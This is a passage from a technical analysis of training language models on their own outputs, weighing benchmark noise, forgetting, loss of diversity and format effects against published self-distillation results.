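Geng and colleagues describe the DPO gains as "small but consistent", and consistency is also evidence of a real effect. If training had no effect and each benchmark were equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of at least seven of the eight rising would be 3.5%, and the chance of at least seven moving in the same direction would be 7%. GSM8K should not really count, because they used its score to choose the settings. Without it, the chance of at least six of the other seven rising is 6%. The same figures apply to the SFT losses, except that choosing settings by GSM8K would tend to hide a loss on that benchmark rather than create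 one.

### How decoding affects the noise

Most of the eight benchmarks score greedy answers, so evaluating the same model twice should give nearly the same result. But greedy scores can be less precise than scores averaged over many samples, and Miller warns against lowering the temperature to gain precision. Suppose that on a true/false test a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Averaging many samples per question gives question scores with a variance of 1/12. Greedy decoding rounds every chance above one half up to 1 and the rest down to 0, which raises the variance to 1/4. On a test of 541 questions, the standard error would rise from 1.2 to 2.2 points, and repeating the test would not reduce it.

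Greedy decoding also makes scores sensitive to tiny changes in the model. Where two tokens are almost equally probable, a small change from training can reverse their order and alter the rest of the answer. If training changed whether the model got 66 GSM8K questions right, in random directions, the score would typically move by about eight questions, or 0.6 points, even though the model had become neither better nor worse. Changes of +0.5 and −0.8 on GSM8K are about that size.

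HumanEval+ has a second source of noise because its pass@10 score uses sampled answers. A problem that the model solves in 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of being solved within ten, so its result can easily differ between two evaluations of the same model. For ordinary HumanEval, *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) reports standard deviations across repeated complete runs of 1.1 points for a Gemini model and 2.0 points for a Qwen model. The difference between two runs would then have a standard deviation of 1.6 to 2.9 points. Pass@10 may not vary by the same amount, but a fall of 3.6 points between one evaluation before training and one after is not far outside that range.

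Wang calculates that on HumanEval, for typical models with scores near 50%, a paired difference has to reach about 8 points to be significant with one answer per problem. Averaging many answers per problem lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. The threshold for pass@10 may lie somewhere between these values, because pass@10 already uses several answers.

Repeated evaluations with sampling similarly show which benchmarks are more reliable. The *Olmo 3* team evaluated 14 models three times each. The average standard deviation was 1.24 points on AlpacaEval and 0.88 on IFEval, but only 0.25 on MATH and 0.22 on MMLU. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports about 0.7 for IFEval over five evaluations of two small models. Geng and colleagues used greedy answers for IFEval, so these figures don't apply directly to their results, but they suggest that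 a change of nearly two points on IFEval is weaker evidence of a real difference than the same change on MMLU would be.

### Variation between training runs

The calculations so far cover noise from the choice of questions and the sampling of answers. The random seed of a training run also adds noise. The paired error includes seed effects that change answers independently of one another, but it misses effects that change many answers together, such as one seed making the model tend to write shorter answers.

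*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) has the closest available measurement of seed noise. It trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, with a different self-training method and three seeds. With the model's reasoning mode on, the standard deviations across seeds were 0.1 points on MMLU, 0.5 on HellaSwag, 1.0 on GPQA and 1.2 on GSM8K. The standard deviation of the four-benchmark average was 0.4 points, as expected if the benchmarks vary independently. If the same held for Llama, an average of eight such benchmarks would have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The DPO gain would then be 1.5 times that, and the SFT drop about four times.

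Seed noise can be far larger. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed, with greedy decoding and a fixed benchmark. The scores varied roughly twice as much as one would expect from the choice of 1,000 questions. If seeds mattered that much for Llama, seed noise could exceed a full point, and even the SFT drop would be within the noise. Seeds probably mattered less for Llama, because Geng and colleagues used low learning rates and trained the model on text to which it already assigned high probability, but only repeated runs could show how much less.

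A check requiring less compute would have been to score several checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from late in each run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) uses variation during training as its measure of benchmark noise. In one of Wang's examples, on a 500-question programming benchmark, averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between two runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors. But checkpoints from one run share a seed, so they can't replace repeated runs with different seeds.

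Picking the best of eight combinations of settings by GSM8K score adds further uncertainty. If all eight were equally good and their scores varied independently by 0.6 points, the best would score about 0.9 points above the average by chance. The DPO run's gain of 0.5 points on GSM8K is smaller than that, so it is no evidence of improvement.

Choosing the setting by its GSM8K score shouldn't bias the other seven scores much if noise is independent across benchmarks, as the Gemma runs suggest. But the choice is nearly random when the settings differ by less than a point. The SFT learning rates spanned a factor of 50, so the −1.2 comes from one setting that may not have been the best of the eight overall. A gentler setting could have lost less.

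This luck should have favoured the chosen SFT run, which makes its drop on GSM8K more surprising. The untrained model may have been lucky on these particular questions, which would make every SFT run look worse. But it would also make the DPO runs look worse, which counts slightly against this explanation.

### How firmly the changes are established

With the error estimated by Wang's rule, the 95% intervals are −2.3 to −0.1 points for SFT, −0.6 to +1.5 for DPO, and +0.6 to +2.7 for DPO's lead over SFT. Fully including seed noise would widen all three.

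The DPO gain is therefore not established, since the result is consistent with a small improvement, no change or a small loss. Geng and colleagues interpreted a gap of this size differently in their larger experiment, where they described their own data as matching the *Tulu 3* data despite an average lead of 0.4 points. The DPO gains in their pilot study, 0.6 points for the 8B model and 1.2 for the 3B model, give some independent support for an improvement, though other models wrote the chosen answers there.

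The SFT drop is more likely real than not, but its size is very uncertain, and a true loss of a few tenths of a point would fit the scores. By contrast, the pilot study's loss of 7.8 points from SFT on weaker models' answers is ten times even the unpaired error.

DPO's lead over SFT is the best supported of the three differences, at least for the equally weighted average. It also matters most for judging whether a rejected answer adds something the model's own answer lacks. But it comes from one run of each method, and SFT scored higher on the two largest benchmarks, MMLU and BigBench-Hard.

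## Competing explanations of the drop

If the 1.2-point drop is real, training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on its own greedy answers made it worse at questions outside the training set. Geng and colleagues suggest overfitting. Other possible causes are forgetting, less varied answers, defects in the greedy text, and a mismatch between the training prompts and the benchmarks. Several could act at once, but they would lower scores on different benchmarks, so the published scores give some evidence about each.

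### Overfitting

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not apply to new ones. The usual sign is that loss keeps falling on the training examples while rising on similar examples kept out of training. More epochs and higher learning rates make overfitting worse.

Overfitting in this strict sense is less likely with greedy answers than with most other data because, unlike sampled answers, they contain no random choices that a model could reproduce reliably only by memorising them. A model that becomes more confident in its greedy answers to the training prompts will probably do so on new prompts too. Its loss on held-out greedy answers would then fall, rather than rise as it usually does with overfitting.

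There is also very little to fit. *Perplexity*, the exponential of the average loss per token, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, measured it for Llama 3 8B Instruct, the predecessor of the model in the experiment. On short Python problems, its perplexity was 4.83 on the dataset's reference solutions and 1.16 on its own. On MATH problems the figures were 2.45 and 1.34. A perplexity of 1.16 corresponds to a loss of about 0.15 nats per token, which training can reduce by 0.15 at most. (These answers were samples that had passed a correctness check, so unfiltered greedy answers may differ somewhat.)

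Overfitting should be most severe with few examples. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on only 800 of its own correct answers. It lost 3.8 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, gained 2.1 on AIME 2025, and lost 1.4 and 1.3 on two other mathematics tests. The average change of −1.1 points is close to the −1.2 for Llama, but Kim and colleagues consider it insignificant. Each AIME contest has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

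The pattern across benchmarks doesn't suggest narrow fitting either. The *Tulu 3* prompts include programming and instruction-following tasks, yet scores on HumanEval+ and IFEval, which test those skills, fell furthest, while MMLU rose. Geng and colleagues describe overfitting "at the expense of broader ability", but this may just mean that training on these answers changed the model's behaviour elsewhere, which is closer to forgetting.

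### Forgetting

Training on new material can damage what a model learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In the simplest version of this explanation, the parameters drift away from values that worked well.

The training settings limit that drift. Geng and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that with their settings changes each parameter by at most about the learning rate per update, and a schedule that gradually lowers the rate. Over a full run, the changes to a parameter could add up to about 0.00001 in the gentlest of the eight SFT runs and about 0.001 in the most aggressive. Developers often store parameters in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values around 0.01 are 0.00006 apart. In this format, a parameter of that size would round back to its starting value after the gentlest run. Drift could therefore matter in some of the runs, but probably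 not in all eight.

How far the parameters move is a poor guide to forgetting in any case. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network to recognise digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Three measures of parameter change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. The best predictor, at 96%, was a measure of how much the network's outputs had changed on the new task:

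$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained one. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and large when the trained model has almost stopped giving answers that the starting model often gave. In their experiments with language models, it explained 71% of the variation.

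This result suggests that a model should forget little when it trains on its own *sampled* answers. Marek, Cho and colleagues point out in *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) that the expected SFT loss on samples from the starting model equals this KL divergence plus a constant. SFT on such samples therefore penalises any change in the model's outputs. To protect against forgetting while a model learns a new task, they also train it on text that it generated beforehand without a prompt.

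In one test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was trained to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Penalising changes in its predictions on self-generated text almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. But ordinary next-token training on text from another model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than using no protection. The suggested explanation is that the model then had to learn a second new distribution as well.

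Greedy answers do not provide the same protection. Training on them pushes the model towards complete certainty, and its KL divergence from the starting model grows without limit as it approaches that point. For three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, one greedy training step of size 1 produces a divergence of 0.07 nats. The greedy answer stays the same throughout, so a high KL divergence wouldn't by itself show that the model had forgotten anything.

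Two sets of experiments measured forgetting after SFT on a model's own answers, with conflicting results. Both used sampled answers that had passed a correctness check, and trained each model on one task before testing it on others. Wu and colleagues compared training on these answers with training on the dataset's reference solutions. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared it with training on answers from the larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The last two columns of the table show the average change on the other tasks, as a percentage of the original score for the first study and in points for the second. Countdown is an arithmetic puzzle.

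| Study | Model | Training task | After SFT on own answers | After SFT on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Python problems | +3.1% | −34.7% |
| | | MATH | +0.3% | −14.1% |
| | Gemma 2 2B | Python problems | −8.1% | −38.2% |
| | | MATH | −1.7% | −36.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IFEval | −6.9 points | −26.2 points |
| | | MMLU | −34.6 points | −28.9 points |
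| | | Countdown | −25.3 points | −24.2 points |
| | Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct | IFEval | −3.0 points | −6.2 points |
| | | MMLU | −14.0 points | −11.9 points |
| | | Countdown | −19.5 points | −29.5 points |

Differences in training methods probably explain much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. They chose it because earlier work had found that it limits such losses. Chen and colleagues trained these two small models at a learning rate of 1e-4, twenty times the highest SFT rate in the Llama experiment. When they lowered the rate to 1e-5, the models forgot less but also learned less of the new task.

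Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a learning rate of 5e-6, the highest that Geng and colleagues tried. SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did for a similar gain on the target task. This is the closest evidence that self-imitation can harm this model. But each run used prompts from a single task, while the 50,000 *Tulu 3* prompts cover many tasks and so should constrain more of the model's behaviour.

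Wu and colleagues attribute the protection to low perplexity. They tested this by training on the reference solutions but ignoring every token with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4). This removed between a fifth and a quarter of the tokens, and Llama's performance losses on other tasks shrank to 0.2% and 0.3%. Greedy answers rarely contain such tokens, because the most likely token has a probability below 0.4 only where the model spreads probability across several options. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) also reports that, in models that handle images as well as text, reasoning written by the model had lower perplexity than GPT-4o's and caused less forgetting.

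Training on newly generated answers also reduces forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that two Qwen models forgot little or nothing if they generated new answers at the start of every epoch. Shenfeld and colleagues trained only on correct answers sampled from the current model at each step, which caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. They also tried SimPO, a relative of DPO, on a fixed set of correct and incorrect answers, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Rejected answers alone therefore don't prevent forgetting, so the better result for DPO in the Llama experiment needs another explanation.

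Forgetting explains the published drop only moderately well. As in the runs with the most forgetting, the training used one fixed set of answers, but the prompts were broad, the learning rates were low, and the model already found the text highly predictable. Forgetting could plausibly have caused a loss of a few tenths of a point, but a large loss from it would be surprising, especially since the score on MMLU, the main test of stored knowledge, went up.

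Limited capacity is unlikely to explain much of the drop. Marek and colleagues found that small models trained on very large amounts of text could store new information only by overwriting old information. Llama-3.1-8B was also trained on a lot of text for its size, but answers it can already predict contain little new information.

### Loss of diversity

SFT on greedy answers sharpens the model's output distribution, so its samples become more alike. This should lower pass@10 scores while leaving greedy scores about the same. Scores based on a single sample should rise if the model's greedy answers are usually right.

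The largest loss in the experiment, six problems, was on HumanEval+. This explanation predicts that, since only that benchmark uses pass@10. But it would take a fair amount of sharpening to lose six problems this way. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, it has a 65% chance of solving it within ten. If sharpening halves the rate to 5%, the chance falls to 40%. About 24 problems would need a drop like that for the model to lose six.

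Sharpening also can't explain the whole drop. HumanEval+ contributes 0.45 points to the 1.2-point fall in the average. TruthfulQA could contribute another 0.21, because its score depends on the probabilities the model gives to fixed answer options, which sharpening changes. Scores on the five benchmarks that use greedy answers also fell, by 0.9 points on average. Sharpening can change greedy answers to new questions through shared parameters, but there is no particular reason for the new answers to be worse.

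In measurements, other kinds of self-training damage diversity less than one might expect. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, applied STaR to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K. In STaR, a model writes out solutions and then trains on those that reach the right answer. They tested the resulting model on six sets of harder mathematics problems.

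| Training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1 | 46.3 |
| STaR | 13.0 | 46.3 |
| One own solution per question, written under a special prompt | 9.3 | 46.9 |

After STaR, single samples were right more often, and the model could still solve just as many problems in 64 attempts, on average across six tests. Its pass@64 fell by 0.3 to 1.6 points on four of the tests and rose on the other two. RRV and colleagues suspect that pass@64 didn't improve because STaR's data contained a narrow set of similar solutions. Greedy answers are even less varied, so training on them could do more harm. Zhu and colleagues measured a fall in entropy after SFT on outside solutions, which is consistent with this explanation.

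This drop in pass@10 could mean that the trained model writes worse programs, or only that its programs are less varied, in which case someone who asks it a question once may be no worse off. We can't tell which without greedy or single-sample HumanEval+ scores for the same two models.

### Repeated rounds and model collapse

*Model collapse* is the decline that can occur when each generation of models trains on text from the one before. Rare content disappears first. Suppose a fact has a 1% chance of appearing in a document, and the next model trains on 100 documents from the current one. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact, in which case a model that learns only from those documents can't pass it on. These losses add up over many generations, and errors in the data can also accumulate.

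Accumulated error cannot explain the drop in the Llama experiment, which had only one round and started from a fully trained model that kept whatever the 50,000 answers did not change. The loss of rare alternatives still applies, and greedy decoding causes more of it in a single round than sampling does, because it leaves out every alternative at once. A second round would add little, since a model that had learned its greedy answers perfectly would write the same ones again.

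Repeated rounds are not always harmful. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, generating new answers every epoch caused less forgetting than training twice on the original set. They discarded incorrect answers in every round, so each new dataset contained information about which answers were right, which a collapsing sequence of models does not receive.

### Defects in greedy text

Greedy decoding can get stuck in a loop. A phrase that has appeared several times becomes more likely to appear again, and greedy decoding never picks the less probable token that would break the cycle. The answer then repeats itself until it is cut off at the length limit. SFT on such answers could teach the model to loop more often, or to stop mid-sentence if the training software adds an end marker where the text was cut.

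Geng and colleagues saw this problem in small models. In their larger experiment, answers averaged 779 tokens from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 1,041 from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, compared with 444 for the chosen answers in the *Tulu 3* preference data. They suggest that the smallest models' answers are so long partly because some repeat tokens until they reach the length limit. They give no such figures for the 8B model, which probably loops less often.

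A small number of loops could still take up a disproportionate share of the training data. If 98% of answers had 500 tokens and 2% had 4,000, the long ones would contain 14% of all tokens. Their share of the effect on training would be smaller, because SFT hardly changes the logit of a token that is already almost certain, and repeated tokens in a loop are. Most of the harm would come from the few tokens that start the loop and from the missing or misplaced ending.

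This explanation predicts losses on tests that need long answers, such as MATH and AlpacaEval 2, and on IFEval, where some instructions limit the length. Scores on all three fell. But it predicts no direct loss on TruthfulQA, where the model doesn't write an answer, and that score fell by 1.7 points. Looping also seems unlikely to do the most damage on HumanEval+, where most solutions are short functions. DPO trained on the same greedy answers without the drop, but this is harder to use as evidence because the 3B model's rejected answers probably had more loops, so DPO would have pushed the model away from looping.

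Wrong answers are another kind of defect, and about one in six greedy answers is wrong on questions like those in GSM8K. But learning these wrong answers changes the model's scores on the training prompts only under sampling, not under greedy decoding.

Checks for correctness or repetition would miss some harmful features of a text. Kim and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write a second set of 800 correct answers with a correct solution in view. SFT on these answers lowered the model's average score on the four mathematics tests by 29.6 points, compared with 1.1 points for SFT on the answers it had written without help. The guided answers were about 2,000 tokens long instead of 12,000 and contained far fewer words such as "wait" and "maybe". They argue that these words mark where a model expresses uncertainty and corrects its reasoning, and that the trained model had learned to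 sound certain without having a solution to rely on.

Greedy decoding might have a similar but milder effect. If "wait" has a 20% probability at several points in an answer, sampled answers will often include it, but the greedy answer never will. This could matter a great deal for reasoning models, but it probably matters much less for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was not built to reason at length. When Kim and colleagues applied a related method to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, the model's AIME 2024 score fell only from 25% to 23%.

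### Mismatch between training and benchmark formats

The training prompts were ordinary requests to a chat model, but benchmark prompts are often formatted differently. Under the *Tulu 3* settings, questions in GSM8K, MATH, BigBench-Hard and TruthfulQA come after several worked examples, and the scoring software must extract the final answer from the model's text. A model that has become more set in its usual chat style might make less use of the examples or state its answer in a form the software misses, and so lose points without getting worse at the task.

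Format effects can be very large after narrow training. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a larger model's answers to Countdown puzzles, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. The model probably began to treat everyday questions like the puzzles, since it can hardly have lost all its knowledge of how to answer them. Chen and colleagues also replaced the layout Meta used in training with plain text labeled "User" and "Assistant", which may have made the drop larger.

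The special-prompt run by RRV and colleagues shows a milder version with a model's own answers. The prompt gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct a problem-solving strategy to follow and four examples. They then trained the model on the resulting solutions and tested it without the instructions or examples. On MATH-500, its pass@1 fell from 37.3% to 31.0%, while its pass@64 stayed at about 88%. The model could still solve as many problems when given 64 attempts, but a single attempt was less likely to be correct. A loss of diversity would produce the opposite pattern.

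If this explanation were right for the Llama experiment, scores should have fallen more on the benchmarks with worked examples. The four with worked examples fell by an average of 1.0 points, while the four without them fell by 1.4. Excluding HumanEval+, where loss of diversity may have contributed, lowers the second figure to 0.7, but the remaining difference is much too small to support the explanation. Prompt format also can't be enough to cause a drop by itself, because both DPO runs used the same prompts and one of them scored above the untrained model. However, DPO is less sensitive to format, since features that the chosen and rejected answers share largely cancel.

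### Tests that would separate the explanations

Loss of diversity is the most convincing explanation for the drop on HumanEval+, because training on greedy outputs is certain to sharpen the model to some degree and this benchmark is the most exposed to that effect. The smaller drops on other benchmarks could come from mild forgetting, text defects or benchmark noise. The published scores are not detailed enough to show which, but most of the tests that could settle this need few resources.

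| Test | What the result would indicate | Run so far? |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on one sampled answer per prompt at temperature 1, with everything else the same | If the drop disappears, greedy targets caused it, by sharpening or through text defects. If it remains, forgetting or format is more likely. | Not on these prompts. Wu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues trained on correct samples, but without a greedy run for comparison. |
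| Greedy, pass@1 and pass@10 scores for the same trained model | Loss of diversity lowers pass@10 but not the other two. | Not for this model. RRV and colleagues compared pass@1 with pass@64 after STaR. |
| SFT after removing looping and cut-off answers | If the drop shrinks, text defects contributed to it. | Not in this experiment, which also has no published count of such answers. |
| The same SFT run with several seeds | A drop that changes sign between seeds is mostly noise. | No. Geng and colleagues used five seeds only in their larger DPO experiment. |
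| KL divergence from the starting model, alongside greedy scores | A small divergence makes substantial forgetting unlikely. A large one could come from forgetting or from sharpening. | Not for this model. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues measured it in theirs, and the latter found a correlation with forgetting of only 0.52. |
| All eight benchmark scores for all eight SFT settings | Overfitting and forgetting should grow with the learning rate and the number of epochs. Noise should not. | Partly. Geng and colleagues trained all eight models but published scores only for the one that did best on GSM8K. |

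## Experiments in which training on own outputs does improve a model

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 1.2 points on average when Geng and colleagues trained it on its own greedy answers. The same model gained 3.5 points on a programming benchmark when Zhang and colleagues at Apple trained it on its own unchecked answers. Both teams used ordinary SFT, so a model can sometimes improve by training on its own answers. The successful experiments differ from SFT on greedy answers in how the developers sample answers, select among them, or score the result.

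### Simple self-distillation

Zhang and colleagues call their method simple self-distillation. They had each model write one solution to each of 10,168 competitive programming problems and discarded only empty answers and single-line stubs. They sampled at a shifted temperature, usually with truncation, and then trained each model on its own samples with the standard SFT loss. They trained the instruct models for 2,500 updates of 32 examples, or nearly eight passes through the data. The peak learning rate was 5e-6, the highest that Geng and colleagues tried for SFT.

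The table shows scores on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems labeled by date. Version 6 here means 131 problems from February to May 2025, and version 5 means 374 older ones. All scores come from ten samples per problem.

| Model | Training temperature | Pass@1, version 6 | Pass@5, version 6 | Pass@1, version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.8 | 12.7 → 16.2 (+3.5) | +1.0 | +0.8 |
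| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0 → 41.5 (+7.5) | +15.8 | +11.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4 → 55.3 (+12.9) | +18.1 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5 → 57.8 (+3.3) | +3.9 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1 → 68.2 (+2.1) | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1 → 74.4 (+5.3) | +1.9 | +3.1 |

The two Qwen instruct models, which were sampled at the highest temperature, improved the most. On hard problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 18.3% to 33.6% at pass@1 and from 31.1% to 54.1% at pass@5. Sharpening alone would be unlikely to raise pass@5 more than it raises pass@1.

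Better decoding without training recovers little of the gain for the Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, and its score stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The trained model beat the best of these scores by 11.8 points. The other three trained Qwen models beat the best scores of their original versions by 5.8, 2.2 and 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues searched for good training temperatures on version 6 itself, which may have inflated those scores, but the 8.5-point gain on the older problems is also large.

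The Llama result is much weaker evidence. Zhang and colleagues decoded the trained Llama at temperature 0.7 with top-k of 20, and the original at 0.9 without top-k. They report no temperature sweep for Llama, but varying the temperature changed the Qwen models' scores by 1.5 to 3.0 points without any training. Llama gained only 0.8 points on the 374 older problems, and about 1.5 points over both sets together. The GPT-OSS-20B comparison has a similar flaw, because only the trained model had truncation at test time.

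### Positions that need precision and positions that need variety

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by a conflict within decoding, which forces any single temperature for the whole answer to be a compromise. At some positions, such as after the code `if n ==`, usually only one value makes sense. They call such a position a *lock*. At others, such as the start of a function body, a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure could each begin a correct program. They call this a *fork*. A low temperature makes stray tokens less likely at locks, but it also makes the model try the same approach every time. A high temperature restores variety at forks but makes stray tokens more likely at locks.

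The paper illustrates this with a small artificial task in which a path succeeds only if it passes one fork and then three locks. At each lock the right token has a probability of 0.75, so plain sampling passes all three 42% of the time. Self-distillation raises that probability to 0.948, and the chance of passing all three to 85%. The original model's best success rate was 8.3%, at a temperature of 0.64. The trained model's best was 13.8%, at a temperature of 2.09, because it chose the right token at the locks reliably enough to allow a lot of variety at the fork.

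The task contains the conflict by design, so it shows only that the explanation could work. Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct offer some direct support. After training, the model put more of its probability on its top-ranked tokens overall. Yet at higher temperatures, more tokens survived truncation than in the original model, and their probabilities were more even.

### The three-part loss

The same account follows from the loss. At a given position, let $S$ be the set of tokens that truncation keeps, $T$ the training temperature, and $q$ the distribution over $S$ from which the original model drew its answers. Write $K_\theta$ for the total probability that the model in training gives to $S$, $p_\theta(\cdot \mid S)$ for its distribution within $S$, and $p_{\theta,T}(\cdot \mid S)$ for that distribution at temperature $T$. Zhang and colleagues show that the SFT loss equals

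$$-\log K_\theta \;+\; (1-T)\,H_{1/T}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid S)\big) \;+\; T\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p_{\theta,T}(\cdot \mid S)\big) \;+\; \text{constant}$$

where $H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_v p(v)^\alpha$ is the Rényi entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy.

The first term falls as the model moves probability into $S$ and away from the tokens that truncation dropped. The second term has a negative coefficient when the temperature is above 1, so training makes the probabilities within $S$ more even. Below 1, training makes them less even. The third term keeps the model's distribution within $S$ close to that of the original model.

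With $T = 1$ and no truncation, $K_\theta = 1$ and the first two terms are zero. The third starts at its minimum because the model being trained is still identical to the original. The expected gradient at the first step is therefore zero, in agreement with the zero-gradient identity.

Greedy decoding is the opposite extreme. It keeps one token in every context, so the distribution within $S$ cannot vary and the second and third terms vanish. This leaves only $-\log K_\theta$, the negative log-probability of the top token. SFT on greedy answers therefore treats every position as a lock, and can directly only sharpen the model's distribution. This is an inference from the formula, since Zhang and colleagues report no training on greedy answers.

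A made-up example shows how much the targets differ. At the lock, one token has a probability of 0.99. At the fork, three tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. In both cases, ten unlikely tokens share the remaining 0.01.

| How the model draws its answers | Target at the lock | Target at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.99, with the unlikely tokens | 0.50, 0.30, 0.19, with the unlikely tokens |
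| Settings for the Qwen instruct models (temperature 1.6, top-k 20, top-p 0.8) | 1 | 0.44, 0.32, 0.24 |
| Settings for Llama (temperature 0.8, top-k 20, top-p 0.8) | 1 | 0.65, 0.35, 0 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |

Llama's settings lie between Qwen's and greedy decoding, and its scores changed accordingly. Pass@5 rose by much less than pass@1, and on the easy problems pass@5 fell from 76.7% to 73.3%.

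None of these targets changes which token ranks first, so greedy scores could improve only if training on some prompts changed the model's outputs on others. Zhang and colleagues scored outputs sampled at temperatures of 0.6 and above. The same training might produce a much smaller gain on the benchmarks that Geng and colleagues used, which were mostly scored with greedy decoding.

A decoder could also reproduce an exact fit without any training, by truncating the original model's distribution with the training settings and then applying the test settings to what is left. Zhang and colleagues prove that temperature, top-k and top-p, applied once each in any order, can only cut off the token ranking at some point and raise the surviving probabilities to the same power. That explains why their sweep found so little, but the sweep did not include two-step decoding. Testing it would show how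 much training adds beyond storing a better decoding rule.

### Training on unusable code

To test whether the gains came from imitating good programs, Zhang and colleagues generated poor training data by sampling from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2.0 without truncation. About 62% of the answers contained no extractable code, and many that began sensibly turned into gibberish in several languages. SFT on all of these answers still raised the model's pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and its pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%.

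Those figures are the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, so they partly reflect luck. But 62 of the 100 beat the original model's pass@1. The test temperature had to stay moderate, since at 1.3 the score was already below the original model's.

This result is strong evidence that correct programs are not the main source of the gain, but it is harder to reconcile with the rest of the theory. Zhang and colleagues prove that training and test temperatures multiply if the fit is exact and training uses no truncation. A model that had fitted these samples perfectly would behave like the original at temperature 1.8 when sampled at 0.9, where the trained model scored best. So either the imperfect fit helped, or the original would also do well at 1.8 with the same test-time truncation (top-k 20 and top-p 0.95). The published sweep does not appear to cover that combination.

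### Scores outside competitive programming

Geng and colleagues trained on a broad mixture of prompts and tested on a broad range of tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained on one kind of problem, and their main scores come from that same kind. They also ran the trained models on other tests, including a version of HumanEval that covers Python and Shell (the command language of Unix systems) and CruxEval, in which the model must give a program's input or output.

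| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.7 → 0.3 | 61.3 → 55.0 | 77.3 → 78.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.0 → 0.3 | 44.6 → 43.3 | 58.5 → 58.1 |
| HumanEval, Python | 65.2 → 67.1 | 87.8 → 88.4 | 95.1 → 94.5 |
| HumanEval, Shell | 25.3 → 29.1 | 47.5 → 31.7 | 51.3 → 50.6 |
| CruxEval, input | 33.9 → 38.8 | 85.5 → 86.8 | 90.3 → 91.6 |
| CruxEval, output | 5.9 → 10.1 | 77.6 → 77.6 | 82.9 → 81.1 |
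| MMLU | 68.4 → 68.3 | 70.6 → 70.0 | 80.2 → 80.1 |
| **Average change (calculated)** | +1.2 | −3.2 | −0.1 |

Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which gained 12.9 points on LiveCodeBench, did not improve on average here. The smaller Qwen model got worse, mostly on Shell. Llama almost stopped solving AIME problems because it often wrote a block of code when the answer had to be a number, so the drop reflects a change of format more than a loss of mathematical skill. Its MMLU score hardly changed after nearly eight passes over its own answers, so self-training at this learning rate need not erase a model's knowledge.

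The two experiments differ less on broad averages than in their headline results. Self-distillation produced large gains on the trained task and small, uneven changes elsewhere.

### Answers that the model has checked itself

Training on unfiltered answers can also make a model worse at programming. In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) sampled answers from Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95, using no reference solutions. After training on all of its complete answers to coding questions, the model scored lower than the original on both of their LiveCodeBench test sets.

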